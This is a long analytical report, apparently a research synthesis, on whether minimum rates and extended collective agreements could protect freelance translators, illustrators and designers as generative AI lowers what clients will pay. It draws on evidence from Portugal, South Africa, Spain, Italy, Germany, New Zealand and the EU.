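Suppose two equally good translators compete for ten commissions, and clients will pay at most €100 for each. If both charge €90, they get five each and earn €450. If one cuts her price to €85, she gets all ten and earns €850, so the other has to follow. They may keep cutting until both charge €70 and earn €350. Each cut made sense for the person who made it, but both are now €100 worse off and have no more work. A minimum of €90 would prevent this, and they wouldn't lose any commissions. The designers in Hasan's interviews had an unwritten price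 rule with the same aim, but nobody could enforce it.

Freelancers on the platform Stanton and Thomas studied still charged well above their costs, so undercutting there was not ruinous. The 113 online freelancers they surveyed in 2023 also reported earning 24% more per hour on their latest job than the least they would have accepted. Freelancers' pricing power depended on clients seeing them as different from one another. If clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable and care more about price, as Siddiq and Zhang conclude, the case for a minimum rate is stronger.

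However, a minimum rate only stops undercutting by rivals who have to obey it, and it has no effect on the price of a chatbot subscription. If better software lowers the ceiling on all ten commissions from €100 to €80, a minimum of €90 still stops the two translators from undercutting each other, but neither gets any work. Each would have earned €400 if they could have charged €80 per commission.

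Freelancers' own use of AI complicates this further. Suppose AI cuts the time a translator needs for a document from two hours to one. Under a minimum of €90 per document, she keeps the benefit of the saved hour because competitors with the same tools cannot undercut her. But she also cannot lower her price to compete with a client's own use of AI. Under a minimum of €45 an hour, she could legally charge €45 for the document. That is low enough if the client would pay up to €50 rather than use AI, but the client gets the whole benefit of her faster work. Negotiators have to choose between these two risks when they decide whether to set the minimum per document or per hour.

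A higher rate can also attract more people, who then compete for the same jobs in ways other than price, such as waiting longer for work or sending more unpaid applications. Benjaafar, Ding and colleagues modelled this in *Labor Welfare in On-Demand Service Platforms* for services that match waiting workers with customers. A floor on pay for time spent on jobs helped workers only if it was low enough. A floor on average pay, which also counts waiting time, helped them more.

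### Do minimum wages speed up automation?

If higher pay makes machines more attractive, firms should automate more after a minimum wage increase. Economists have tested this mainly for low-wage employees and factory robots.

Lordan and Neumark (2018) sorted low-wage jobs in the United States by the tasks involved, assuming that routine tasks are the easiest to automate, and compared what happened to those jobs after minimum wage increases. Aaronson and Phelan, who used a similar method, report that both teams found losses in routine jobs. In their earlier paper, *Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2016), they found that growth in other low-wage jobs kept the short-run effect on workers' employment small, but people who had held routine office-type jobs fell behind in pay.

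Aaronson and Phelan suspected that the losses would grow as automation became cheaper, so they compared 2010–2018 with 1999–2009. The employment loss associated with routine work after a minimum wage increase was twice as large in the later period. Jobs that involve dealing with people still grew, but apparently no longer by enough to offset the loss. This fits the idea of a falling ceiling, although much else changed after the financial crisis. They also inferred automation from the kinds of jobs that disappeared, and could follow employment for only two years after each increase.

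*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, tracks robot adoption by American firms from 1992 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the study covers roughly 240,000 manufacturing firms and identifies robot users from their imports. To isolate the effect of the minimum wage, the team compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border. A 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 8.4% more robot adoption. If 100 out of 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, that increase would mean about eight more. The study did not measure how many people lost their jobs as a result.

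Results from other countries suggest that the effect of minimum wages on automation depends on the technology and the firm. *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* (2021) compares neighbouring cities across provincial borders and finds that minimum wages had almost no effect on robot adoption between 2004 and 2007 but a much larger effect later. After Turkey raised its minimum wage by 33.5% in 2016, medium-sized and large firms imported significantly more robots, but the average firm did not.

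Firms that automate do not necessarily employ fewer people. Freeman (2020) estimated that one robot replaced about 15 workers at Chinese manufacturers, but found that firms with robots increased total employment and average wages, presumably because they produced and sold more. In *Now You See It, Now You Don’t*, Bilokha, Hasan and colleagues found that minimum wage increases in the United States had no significant average effect on employment, although firms that had difficulty raising money did cut jobs. Small publishers with little cash might likewise cut freelance work in response to a minimum rate.

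None of these studies includes generative AI, and freelancers' clients could respond faster than factories. A robot is a large investment that takes time to install, while a client can try a chatbot on the next commission. But many of the most price-sensitive clients may have left already. When AI costs almost nothing, the most a client will pay a translator is roughly what the difference in quality is worth to them, so those who still pay for one mostly care about that difference. A moderate minimum rate might drive away few of the remaining clients, but it would not bring back the others.

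### Steering how clients use AI

The ceiling depends partly on how clients use AI, which workers and clients can also negotiate. Changing the price of correction work is one way to influence that use. Aaronson and Phelan mention Downey's (2019) argument that minimum wages can slow automation when the new machines need low-paid workers to run them. AI translation is similar if the client hires a freelancer to check the output.

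Suppose that €50 of the €60 cost of the AI translation is a freelancer's checking fee. If an agreement raises this fee to €80, the AI translation costs €90, and the ceiling for a full human translation rises from €100 to €130. But the client may skip the check instead. If an unchecked AI translation is worth €200 and costs €10, it leaves the client €190 better off, compared with €170 for the checked version. The client will then choose the unchecked version, and the ceiling will rise only to €110. Higher checking fees therefore protect human translation best where clients can't risk publishing mistakes.

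Pay also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson examined 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018 in *Beyond Job Displacement*. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and kept the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the job, and wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as tracking stock and calculating prices. More people could now do the job, so wages fell by 13% while employment rose by 175%.

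Software that looks up terminology and fixes the layout would leave translators with mostly skilled work. If AI writes the whole text and the translator only removes obvious errors, many more people can compete for the job. An agreement that steers clients towards the first use could support pay in a way that a minimum rate alone cannot. But the accounting clerks' higher wages came with almost a third fewer jobs, so such an agreement may mainly benefit those who are already well established.

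Clients may have their own reason to accept limits on automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces sales for all firms in the market. Each firm keeps the full saving from replacing its own workers but bears only a fraction of the lost sales, so firms together may automate more than is good for them. Falling wages would make automation less attractive but would not remove this problem. The argument is persuasive only if displacement is widespread. Translators buy a tiny share of the books that publishers sell, so a publisher that replaces them has little reason to worry about lost sales.

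## How do governments extend agreements, and how many workers do they reach?

Cazes, Garnero and colleagues report in *Collective bargaining systems and workers' voice arrangements in OECD countries* that two-thirds of OECD countries have a procedure for extending collective agreements or an equivalent. Extension works best where most employers belong to an association, so it is hard to transfer to freelance markets, where many clients belong to none.

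### From agreement to order

Extension starts with a signed agreement. Suppose that in a country that lets freelancers bargain, a translators' union and an association of translation agencies agree on a minimum of €0.12 a word. At first, only the association's member agencies have to pay it. Usually one of the two sides then asks the labour ministry to extend the agreement, although the OECD reported that France's ministry could act without a request.

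Many ministries next check whether the signatories represent enough of the sector. The most common threshold requires the member firms of the employers' association to employ more than half of the sector's workers. A few countries also expect the unions to represent a majority. Most governments check only once, but in Switzerland the signatories must stay above 50% throughout the agreement.

Automation could end an extension under the Swiss rule. A sector might have 1,000 employees, 600 of them at signatory firms. If those firms replace 250 people with software and the other firms replace nobody, the signatories employ 350 of the remaining 750 workers, or 47%. The extension then expires, and the non-signatory firms can go back to paying less.

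Representativeness tests also need reliable membership records. Portugal could introduce a test quickly in 2012 because its compulsory annual survey of firms already recorded membership of employers' organisations. Cazes and colleagues call this an exception and warn that unions and employers' organisations may overstate their membership to gain influence.

Some governments consider the public interest as well. Norway extends an agreement if foreign workers have, or could end up with, worse terms than those in national agreements or those normal for the job. Since 2017, France's ministry has been able to refuse an extension that would harm competition. Freelancers might pass a test like Norway's, which depends on evidence of undercutting, more easily than a headcount. Switzerland can waive the majority requirement for unions that prove their sector's workers are unusually hard to organise,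 which is also true of freelancers who work alone at home.

The ministry may then exempt some firms. Between 2007 and 2015, Dutch firms asked for 191 individual exemptions and received 58. In one Swiss case in 2012, the exemption covered all firms with an annual turnover below 1.2 million francs. Negotiators can also write separate terms for small firms. The Dutch metal industry has one agreement for firms with at least 35 employees and another for smaller firms. Exemptions by size would leave a larger gap in coverage in freelance markets, where the client is often a café that needs a menu or a small firm that needs one contract translated.

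Finally, the ministry issues an order that binds the rest of the sector. In Portugal this often happens long after the agreement is signed, according to IZA World of Labor. In Belgium, Italy and Spain, agreements can apply retroactively, to varying degrees, even to firms that did not sign. In a market that AI is changing quickly, a price per word could be out of date before it bound most clients, and a retroactive price would leave clients owing more for translations they had already paid for.

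### Automatic extension

In France, unions and employers' organisations frequently ask for agreements to be extended, and Eurofound's *Working life country profile for France* reports that the ministry grants virtually all requests. Cazes and colleagues estimate that extension accounted for only 25 percentage points of the country's high coverage in 2012, because member firms of employers' organisations already employed most of the workforce. In Spain, a sectoral agreement covers all firms in its sector by default, without a separate order. This default coverage added about 6 points in 2008.

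Portugal extended agreements almost as routinely until its debt crisis. In 2012 it introduced a representativeness test, which it dropped in 2017. Between 2010 and 2014, the share of workers covered by newly concluded agreements fell from 54.1% to 10%. Yet the share covered by any agreement in force fell only from 85.4% to 80.5%, because old agreements remained valid. By 2013, at least half of Portugal's valid agreements were more than eight years old.

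An eight-year-old agreement can still protect an employee's holidays or overtime pay. It would do much less for a translator, because its per-word rates would predate ChatGPT. Freelancers would therefore need frequent renegotiation as well as wide coverage.

### Conditional extension

Germany rarely extends agreements, and in 2008 extension added only 0.4 percentage points to coverage. A committee of unions, employers and government must approve each extension, and employers can in effect veto it. Germany abandoned its 50% threshold in 2015, partly because the rule was too rigid, but kept the veto. If a freelance market copied this design, clients could block any rate they did not want to pay.

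Many German firms follow a sectoral agreement without belonging to the association that signed it. In 2013, about 20% of establishments did so, while sectoral agreements bound another 49%. The voluntary followers paid better than firms that ignored the agreements but worse than those bound by them, and they could choose which terms to follow or stop at any time. A published fee scale for illustrators might influence prices in the same way, mostly among clients who can afford its rates.

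The Netherlands extends agreements much more often, although its criteria are fairly strict and an agreement must state in advance which firms it exempts. Dutch politicians often cite the public interest when arguing for limits on extension, but ministers are reluctant to interfere. Extension added 10.8 percentage points to Dutch bargaining coverage in 2016.

In South Africa, unions and employers' federations form bargaining councils, each for a particular industry and region. According to IZA World of Labor, a council's agreements bind all employers in its industry and region, including those outside the federations. Workers in an industry without a council have no such agreement. Regional boundaries also suit factories better than freelancers, who may live in Durban and work for a client in Cape Town.

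### Italy's courts

Italy has no procedure for extending agreements. Its constitution entitles workers to pay "commensurate with the quality and quantity of their work", and when an employee sues for fair pay, judges often use the minimum wage in the relevant sectoral agreement as the measure. The European Trade Union Institute's website worker-participation.eu cites an OECD estimate of 100% coverage for 2019 and an Italian government advisory council's figure of 95.3% for 2022.

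This approach avoids the representativeness test, but somebody has to go to court, and the judge has discretion over the result. It also depends on the judge having a credible agreement to consult. Small employers increasingly sign "pirate" agreements with unions that have few members, on terms that undercut the main agreements. The number of registered sectoral agreements rose from 400 in 2010 to 1,084 in 2024, and the three main union confederations signed only a minority of them. Clients of freelancers could similarly find a small, friendly association that would agree to a low rate. A representativeness test for the workers' side helps prevent this.

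### Coverage and density

The table shows the share of employees covered by collective agreements. Most figures come from Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026), which uses OECD data. The British range comes from worker-participation.eu, and the older American figure comes from the reference article *Collective agreement coverage*.

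| Country | Coverage | Year | How agreements reach firms that did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 98.0% | 2024 | The ministry extends nearly all of them |
| Italy | 95–100% | 2019–2022 | Courts use them to judge fair pay |
| Spain | 92.1% | 2024 | They apply to the whole sector by default |
| Portugal | 83.3% | 2023 | The ministry commonly extends them |
| Netherlands | 72.1% | 2024 | The ministry commonly extends them, with conditions |
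| Germany | 49.0% | 2024 | The ministry rarely extends them |
| United Kingdom | 40–65% | Latest available | No extension |
| United States | 12.1% | 2020 | No extension |

The OECD earlier put collective bargaining coverage in the United Kingdom at 26.9% for 2019. The rise to at least 40% within a few years probably reflects a change in measurement more than growth in bargaining, especially as the country has no industry-level agreements in the private sector.

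Ranking the countries by union density would give a very different order. Density is 30.2% in Italy, 22.0% in the United Kingdom, 14.1% in Germany and 10.1% in France, according to worker-participation.eu. German employees are more likely than French ones to belong to a union, but only half as likely to be covered by a collective agreement. In the United States, which does not extend agreements, coverage stays close to membership. In 2015, 14.8 million people there were union members and 16.4 million had union representation. At the same ratio, coverage of 12.1% in 2020 implies a density of about 11%.

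Employers' organisations matter more than unions for bargaining coverage. Across OECD countries, Cazes and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between coverage and the share of employees whose firms belong to an employers' organisation, compared with 0.64 between coverage and union density. A campaign to recruit freelancers into unions may therefore achieve little unless somebody also organises their clients.

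Coverage can also be low in the industries that hire freelancers even when the national average is high. WageIndicator's *Netherlands* (2025) reports that agreements cover 99% of Dutch employees in public administration but only 17.4% in specialist business services, which include advertising, design and translation firms. An extension for Dutch designers would have few existing agreements to build on, despite the country's high overall coverage.

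### The European Union's 80% benchmark

The European Union adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages in October 2022. It requires any member state where collective agreements cover fewer than 80% of workers to create conditions that support collective bargaining and to draw up an action plan to raise coverage gradually. It does not require governments to reach 80%.

The OECD counts ten of the 27 member states above the threshold, while worker-participation.eu counts eight, although both use the same database. Slovenia may explain part of the difference. The database's latest figure for Slovenia is 83.1%, from 2016, but the country's statistical office estimates that coverage was 66.3% in 2024. Germany and the Netherlands are both below the threshold.

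Denmark, supported by Sweden, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the whole directive. Both countries rely on strong unions and employers' organisations rather than extension. Denmark argued that the directive interfered with pay and the right of association, which the EU treaties leave to national governments.

The Court upheld most of the directive on 11 November 2025. The treaties rule out only direct interference in these two areas (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court confirms the validity of a large part of the Directive*, 2025), so EU law may still affect pay indirectly. The Court annulled the criteria that governments had to use when setting statutory minimum wages, and a rule against lowering automatically indexed minimum wages. It kept the provisions on collective bargaining, partly because they do not oblige governments to get more workers to join unions.

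The duty to draw up action plans therefore still applies. But the benchmark measures coverage of employees, so a government could reach 80% without protecting any freelancers.

### How many self-employed people have an agreement?

The OECD's database does not show how many self-employed people work under a collective agreement. Its researchers describe countries that have given some self-employed groups bargaining rights, but those groups may not have reached any agreements. Cazes (2023), in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, reports that workers in flexible forms of work, including platform work, are 50% less likely than standard workers to belong to a union. This suggests that their coverage by agreements is also low, although union membership and coverage can differ widely.

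If one Dutch worker in eight were a freelancer and no agreement covered any freelancers, coverage of all workers would be 63% instead of 72%.

Adding freelancers to the official statistics would not be enough to fix this. The OECD's adjusted coverage rate leaves out people who have no right to bargain, such as police officers in some countries. The same rule would leave out freelancers whom competition law prevents from negotiating. A country could then appear to have higher coverage simply because it denied more freelancers the right to bargain.

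### New Zealand's Fair Pay Agreements

New Zealand tried to introduce sector-wide bargaining by law, although most bargaining there took place firm by firm. Its Labour government's Fair Pay Agreements Act came into force on 1 December 2022. According to the law-firm site kliemt.blog, a union could start negotiations for a whole industry or occupation if it had the support of 1,000 workers or 10% of the workforce. In an occupation with 50,000 workers, 2% support was therefore enough. A union could also qualify through a public interest test, for example because the workers were vulnerable.

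The system needed no separate extension. According to the industry notice *Fair Pay Agreements*, the terms would have applied to every employer in the industry or occupation, including those that took no part in the talks. A public body, the Employment Relations Authority, could also set minimum terms for a whole industry. This made the system promising for sectors with weak employers' associations, because employers could not block an agreement by staying unorganised.

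After the 2023 election, a new centre-right government repealed the act with effect from 20 December 2023, little more than a year after it came into force. HRNZ's *Fair Pay Agreements Act Repealed* records that unions and employers had not finalised any agreements. No worker therefore lost existing terms, and no group of workers had a pay rise to defend.

Other systems have also changed with politics. Greece had no extension procedure for several years until September 2018, and its most recent coverage figure, from 2017, is only 13.1%. Portugal's representativeness test lasted five years, but Portugal still had old agreements in force when its rules changed. New Zealand had none, and a new scheme for freelancers would be similarly exposed to political change until it produced its first agreements.

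New Zealand may bring back its Fair Pay Agreements. The Labour Party promised to restore the system shortly before the November 2026 election, according to News Wire's *Labour pledges minimum wage tied to inflation and Fair Pay return* (2026). Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the coalition fell short of a majority and needed the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. Even if Labour could restore the old act, freelancers would need a broader version, because the employment ministry's record of the scheme, MBIE's *Fair Pay Agreements legislation*, describes a system for employees.

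## What do extended agreements do to wages, employment and contracting out?

When a government extends a collective agreement, it usually raises pay for some of the newly covered workers. But most studies that compare similar industries or districts find that firms employ fewer people as a result. In Portugal, firms also gave slightly more work to independent contractors, whom the agreements did not cover. Freelancers could therefore get more work if an agreement excludes them and less if it covers them.

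### Fewer hires in Portugal

Until 2011, Portugal's labour ministry extended about 90% of sectoral agreements, at different times for different industries. Each agreement set pay floors for many kinds of job, so about 30,000 separate floors were in force. In *30,000 minimum wages*, Martins (2014) used the differences in timing to measure the effect of extensions, with monthly social security records for every firm in the country.

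The construction agreement of 2010 set monthly wage floors from €380 for apprentices to €841 for directors and managers, when the ordinary national minimum wage was €475. The ministry extended it in July, with effect from January, to most of an industry with 300,000 workers. Officials expected the new floors to affect 60,000 people, 25,000 of whom earned at least 6% below them. Most of the firms that paid below the floors had fewer than ten employees.

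Martins compared industries that had just received an extension with other industries in the same month, using the equation

log *E*ᵢₜ = β*X*ᵢₜ + αᵢ + γⱼₜ + εᵢₜ,

where *E*ᵢₜ is employment in industry *i* in month *t*, and *X*ᵢₜ is 1 during the four months after an extension and 0 otherwise. The term αᵢ removes permanent differences between industries, γⱼₜ removes anything that affected the whole of a broader sector *j* in that month, and εᵢₜ is random error. The remaining change after an extension is β.

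Employment fell by 2% after agreements were extended. Firms hired over 4% fewer people, while the number who left did not change. In firms with nine or fewer employees, employment fell by 2.6%. Firms' total wage bill fell by 2.2%, so any raises cost less than firms saved by hiring fewer people. The 2014 draft found no change in the average wage, but the published version, *30,000 Minimum Wages* (2021), reports that pay rose for people who stayed in their jobs.

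The result held in a check based on extensions that the ministry had announced but never put into force. However, the result covers only four months, and many of the firms were in a recession. They also owed back pay, because the average extension took effect ten months before its publication. Another Portuguese study, summarised by IZA World of Labor, used data from 1986 to 2009 and found that dismissals also rose, mainly in firms whose labour costs increased most.

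### The sudden stop of 2011

A new Portuguese government took office on 21 June 2011 and immediately stopped issuing extensions. Because the ministry usually took several months to process each one, the decision also blocked the extension of agreements that unions and employers had signed since the beginning of March, when nobody could have expected it. Hijzen and Martins (2020), in *No Extension without Representation?*, compared these agreements with ones signed shortly before March, which the ministry had extended. This method, regression discontinuity, works if the two groups of sectors differ only in whether they signed before or after the cutoff date.

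Employment growth between October 2010 and October 2011 was 5 to 10 percentage points lower where the ministry had extended the agreement. This effect is much larger than the 2% in the earlier study, and back pay may explain part of it. Firms outside the employers' association typically owed about six months of wage increases at once, during a recession when many were short of cash. Hijzen and Martins estimated that if agreements had been extended without delay, the effect on these firms would have been about 40% smaller in one version of the analysis and would have disappeared in another.

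The comparison rests on only 31 agreements. The sectors on either side of the date also differed in firm size, exports and earlier job growth, so Hijzen and Martins had to adjust for these. Martins also had a stake in the question because he was Portugal's Secretary of State for Employment from 2011 to 2013 and shared responsibility for the suspension, as the paper discloses. The study adds to the evidence that extensions reduced employment in that recession, but its estimate of how many jobs were lost is much less reliable.

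### Neighbouring districts in South Africa

Because South Africa's bargaining councils are regional, a furniture workshop may have to follow an agreement while a similar workshop in the next town does not. Magruder (2012), in *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms*, compared such neighbours in furniture manufacturing, construction, retail, and hotels and restaurants between 2000 and 2003. Employment in an industry was 8 to 13% lower where a council agreement applied. According to IZA World of Labor, wages were 10 to 15% higher, and the job losses occurred only in firms with fewer than ten employees.

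Unions and employers choose where to form a council, and they may choose places where employment would have been different anyway. To reduce this problem, Magruder predicted a district's status from whether other districts in the same administrative area had an agreement. He also varied the weight he gave to towns within 5, 30 and 50 miles. The estimated job loss stayed between 7 and 8%, although it was not statistically significant when he used only the 50-mile radius. Firms moving across the boundary could not explain the result either.

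*Employment effects of bargaining council decisions* (Flowerday, Rankin and Schöer, 2017) uses a database of council agreements, built from government gazettes, to estimate that an updated, extended agreement reduced employment by about 8%. It also finds that the average employee earned 42% less than the agreed minimum. If so many employers ignored the minimum, it is hard to see why it would have reduced employment so much. Some of the apparent underpayment may be measurement error, since European studies also find more underpayment when they use surveys instead of social security records.

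Agreements can also raise pay in firms that don't have to follow them. Bassier (2021), in *The impact of centralized bargaining on spillovers and the wage structure*, used South African tax records from 2008 to 2018 and found that wages rose sharply in firms covered by bargaining councils, and also in uncovered firms that competed with them for workers. In a perfectly competitive market, workers who lost covered jobs would have pushed wages down in uncovered firms. The increase is easier to explain if employers have power to set wages and had to offer more to keep their staff. Higher pay for staff translators might raise freelance fees in the same way, if freelancers could realistically get staff jobs.

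### Old agreements and falling demand in Spain and Italy

Spanish agreements set pay floors by province, sector and skill, often for several years. *Staggered contracts and unemployment during recessions* (Adamopoulou, Díez-Catalán and Villanueva, 2025) compared workers whose agreements dated from before a recession with workers whose agreements came up for renewal at other times. Under the older agreements, people who earned close to the floor received larger raises but were then much more likely to be out of work, and the effect lasted. The study found this only where agreements ran for a long time.

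Negotiators respond to bad news when they have the chance. IZA World of Labor reports that Spanish agreements signed just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 contained raises one percentage point smaller than those signed just before.

In Italy, agreed pay floors already reach almost the whole workforce, so researchers study the effects of raising them rather than comparing covered and uncovered firms. Fanfani (2023) compared workers in the same sector and area who were covered by different agreements, and found that higher agreed wages increased actual pay and significantly reduced employment. Devicienti and Fanfani (2024), in *Firms' margins of adjustment to wage growth*, found that the less efficient firms shrank and became less profitable. The most efficient firms kept their size but replaced some high-wage workers with low-wage ones.

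### Work that moves to contractors

Portuguese firms report both their employees and their independent contractors to the social security system. The contractors are known as *recibos verdes* ("green receipts"), and neither labour law nor the extended pay floors apply to them. Martins found that in the four months after an extension, the number of these contractors rose by 1.4% and firms' total spending on them rose by 1.1%. The published version of the paper also reports increases of over 1% in both.

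This is direct evidence that agreements for employees can create work for freelancers, but it does not show that fees went up. The number of contractors rose by 1.4% and their total pay by 1.1%, so average pay per contractor fell by about 0.3%, which is practically no change.

The rise in contractors was also small compared with the fall in employees. The average industry in the data had about 2,100 employees and 214 contractors, so a 2% fall means 42 fewer employees and a 1.4% rise means three more contractors, or one for every 14 jobs lost. The number of employees who left did not rise, so most of the new contractors had probably not recently lost a staff job in the same industry. Some may have been people firms would otherwise have hired as employees.

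Two details make it less certain that extensions led firms to spend more on contractors. Spending was already higher in the months before an extension. Firms may have been preparing for it, since the ministry approved nearly every request, but something else may have caused the rise. Small firms, where employment fell most, also did not increase their spending on contractors, though they should have had the strongest reason to switch if firms were mainly trying to avoid the pay floors.

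*Minimum Wages and the Rise in Solo Self-Employment* (Ganserer, Gregory and Zierahn, 2022) found a larger shift over a longer period in Germany. It examined the country's first industry minimum wages, in construction, roofing, electrical work and painting, using synthetic control to compare each industry with a weighted mix of industries that had no minimum wage. Six years after the minimum wage began, it had raised the share of solo self-employed people by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The increase was largest in eastern Germany, where the minimum was 75 to 92% of the median wage, compared with 58 to 69% in the west.

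Ganserer and colleagues also found that revenues fell for solo self-employed people, especially young people who started their businesses after the minimum wage took effect. They argue that as the industries shrank, skilled employees faced fewer and worse-paid jobs and set up on their own instead, so more freelancers had to share the available work. Only qualified workers could legally set up on their own in these trades, but anyone can become a copywriter, so the same pressure could bring many more competitors into copywriting.

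On this evidence, freelancers' organisations might prefer to stay outside an employees' agreement, because higher staff costs lead employers to commission more freelance work. Or they might want to join it, because employers can otherwise use freelancers to avoid the agreement, which threatens staff jobs and pushes more people into an already crowded freelance market. A minimum rate for freelancers would stop employers from avoiding the agreement this way, but clients can now use generative AI instead.

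Suppose a drawing costs a publisher €100 from a staff illustrator, €105 from a freelancer or €115 from an AI system, including correction time and an allowance for lower quality. If an agreement raises the staff illustrator's cost to €110, the publisher switches to the freelancer. If the agreement also sets a freelance minimum of €110, switching saves nothing and the staff illustrator keeps the work.

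If the cost of the AI route falls to €107, the freelancer still gets the commission at €105 under an agreement that covers only employees. If the agreement also covers freelancers, the publisher uses AI and neither illustrator is paid. Including freelancers therefore protects employees only while AI costs the client more than either of them. Once AI is cheaper, the same rule could lead the client to use it for work that a freelancer would otherwise have done.

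### Lower inequality and coordinated bargaining

Extension helps some low-paid workers. Hijzen and Martins compared people who did the same kind of job and stayed employed. Extensions raised wage growth by about five percentage points at the 5th percentile of pay. They found no clear effect at the 20th percentile or above, so the agreements reduced inequality by raising the lowest wages. In Germany, IZA World of Labor links about a quarter of the growth in inequality at the lower end of the pay range between 1995 and 2004 to falling coverage by collective agreements.

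Agreed pay scales can also narrow the pay gap between men and women. After the US state of Wisconsin replaced collective bargaining for teachers with individual pay negotiations, the gap widened, mainly because women, especially young women with little experience, were less likely to negotiate for higher pay. Freelancers negotiate nearly every job individually, so a published minimum rate could help those who find it hard to ask for more.

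Raising pay floors can help higher earners more than the lowest paid. Cappellari and Fanfani (2026), in *Collective Bargaining and the Wage Structure*, found that increases in Italian pay floors averaging 2.2% raised average daily wages by the same percentage. But pay hardly changed at the 10th percentile and rose most near the top, so inequality grew. A sector-wide pay scale for freelancers could also widen inequality if it helped those with established clients more than the lowest paid.

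The OECD finds better employment in countries with coordinated bargaining, where negotiators in different sectors and firms take account of one another and of the state of the economy. Wage differences are smallest under sectoral bargaining. But productivity grows more slowly in centralised systems that leave firms little room to negotiate. Most freelancers have no organisation that could take part in coordinated bargaining, so they could not expect the same employment benefits from a minimum rate alone.

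Across countries, extension has no clear link with unemployment. Murtin and co-authors, whose work Hijzen and Martins summarise, compared unemployment with the gap between collective bargaining coverage and union density, which is large in countries that rely on extension. They found no systematic relationship, although the results were worse where taxes add more to the cost of employing someone. The gap also includes non-union workers whose employers signed the agreement or chose to follow it, so it measures extension imprecisely.

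This is consistent with the finding that extension reduces employment in a particular industry. If a hotel hires fewer people because of an agreement and a shop hires the others, employment falls in hotels but not in the country as a whole. The national result is good evidence that extension need not cause mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring for a translator, who needs either translation work or another trade that is hiring.

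### Do insiders use extensions to shut out rivals?

Large employers can gain from higher pay floors if the floors hurt their rivals more. Magruder explains his results with a model in which large unionised firms already pay high wages, small firms pay the market rate, and a bargaining council sets a wage in between. If, for example, a large firm pays 20 rand an hour and a small one pays 12, a council rate of 16 lowers the large firm's costs and raises its competitor's. The data fit this pattern fairly well, because wages rose mostly in small firms and little or not at all in large ones.

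A dispute in South Africa's clothing industry shows how this can happen. *Job Destruction in the South African Clothing Industry*, from the think tank Centre for Development and Enterprise, describes how a clothing workers' union and employers mostly based in Cape Town tried for ten years to impose higher labour costs on factories in Newcastle, a town in northern KwaZulu-Natal. Many of these factories did not pay the bargaining council's rising minimum wages and levies. In 2010 and 2011, the council went to the labour courts to pressure some of them and close them down. The think tank blames the extensions and this campaign for job losses, but the case alone cannot show how many jobs would have survived without them.

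Nattrass and Seekings (2012) argue that councils let well-organised employers and workers pursue their own interests at the expense of less organised ones. They add that councils can push firms to use more machinery and fewer unskilled workers.

Extended agreements can favour existing workers as well as existing firms. When Portuguese firms responded to extensions by hiring less, people who already had jobs kept them and jobseekers lost out. In South Africa, Magruder found that employees under a council agreement had been at their workplace 18 to 19% longer on average, which is consistent with fewer newcomers finding work. IZA World of Labor also reports that people started more businesses on the side of the boundary without an extended agreement.

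The Portuguese evidence on whether members of employers' associations gain at outsiders' expense is much less reliable. The table shows four of Hijzen and Martins's estimates of how extension changed employment growth, in percentage points. These estimates depend heavily on two agreements signed shortly before March 2011 that the ministry never extended.

| Measure of employment | Firms outside the association | Member firms |
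|---|---|---|
| Growth, all agreements | −11.2 | +17.9 |
| Growth, without the two agreements | −5.4 (not statistically significant) | −9.8 |
| Change in growth from the previous year, all agreements | −17.9 | +25.7 |
| Change in growth from the previous year, without the two agreements | −12.2 | −5.1 |

Hijzen and Martins prefer the last two rows because they account for how fast each group was already growing. Outsiders do worse than members in both. But the estimate for member firms changes from a large gain to a loss when two agreements are left out, so it is weak evidence of whether those firms benefited.

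Defenders of extension reply that representativeness rules limit abuse, since an association that represents most of a sector should negotiate terms that most firms can afford. The Netherlands has fairly strict rules, and an earlier study by Hartog and co-authors found that extension made little difference there. But Hijzen and Martins tested the idea directly in Portugal and found that agreements with more representative associations did not have clearly better effects on employment. Very few of the Portuguese associations passed the 50% mark, so the test could not show whether a majority rule works. Large firms may also dominate an association with many small members, and then counting the workforce of all members would not help. Hijzen and Martins suggest adding a public-interest test.

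Exemptions address the problem more directly, but workers who come under them are paid less. *Opting Out of Centralized Collective Bargaining* (Dustmann, Giannetto and colleagues, 2025) found that when Italian employers left the national agreements, wages fell, while employment rose and workers stayed longer with their firms. Workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs may be better off as a result, but an exemption only lowers pay for those who would have kept them.

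In a freelance market, the insiders could include clients that already use AI. A large publisher that illustrates its books with an image generator would lose little from a high minimum rate for illustrators, while smaller rivals that still commission drawings would have to pay more. Established illustrators might also agree to a rate that clients would not pay beginners, especially as entry-level jobs have already become scarce on platforms such as Upwork. Counting the signing companies' workers would not reveal either conflict. A better test would be how many commissions the signatories buy and whether the workers' side includes beginners.

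### From employees to freelancers

In Portugal, the fall in hiring had little effect on people who already had jobs. A similar fall would affect experienced freelancers as well as newcomers, because clients hire freelancers separately for each commission.

The 2% estimate is not a sound basis for predicting how many commissions freelancers would lose under a minimum rate. It is an average over many industries and many sizes of pay rise, and most of the firms had to raise pay only for their lowest-paid staff. It also comes from a period when a firm's alternatives to an employee were mainly other workers, conventional machines or producing less. The online clients in Stanton and Thomas's data were very sensitive to price even then.

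The evidence on timing is easier to apply. Back pay seems to have made the Portuguese job losses worse, so extended freelance rates should apply only to new commissions. The Spanish results are also a reason not to fix rates for several years, because a new AI model can cut demand as suddenly as a recession does. Agreements could run for a year at most, or let either side reopen the rates when the number of commissions falls by an agreed amount.

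Higher pay for the lowest paid could also carry over to freelancers if clients have been using their buyer power to keep fees down. Bassier's results suggest that South African employers had such power, but nobody has run an equivalent test for publishers or translation agencies. To find out, researchers would need to track fees and commissions before and after an extension, and record which lost commissions went to AI.

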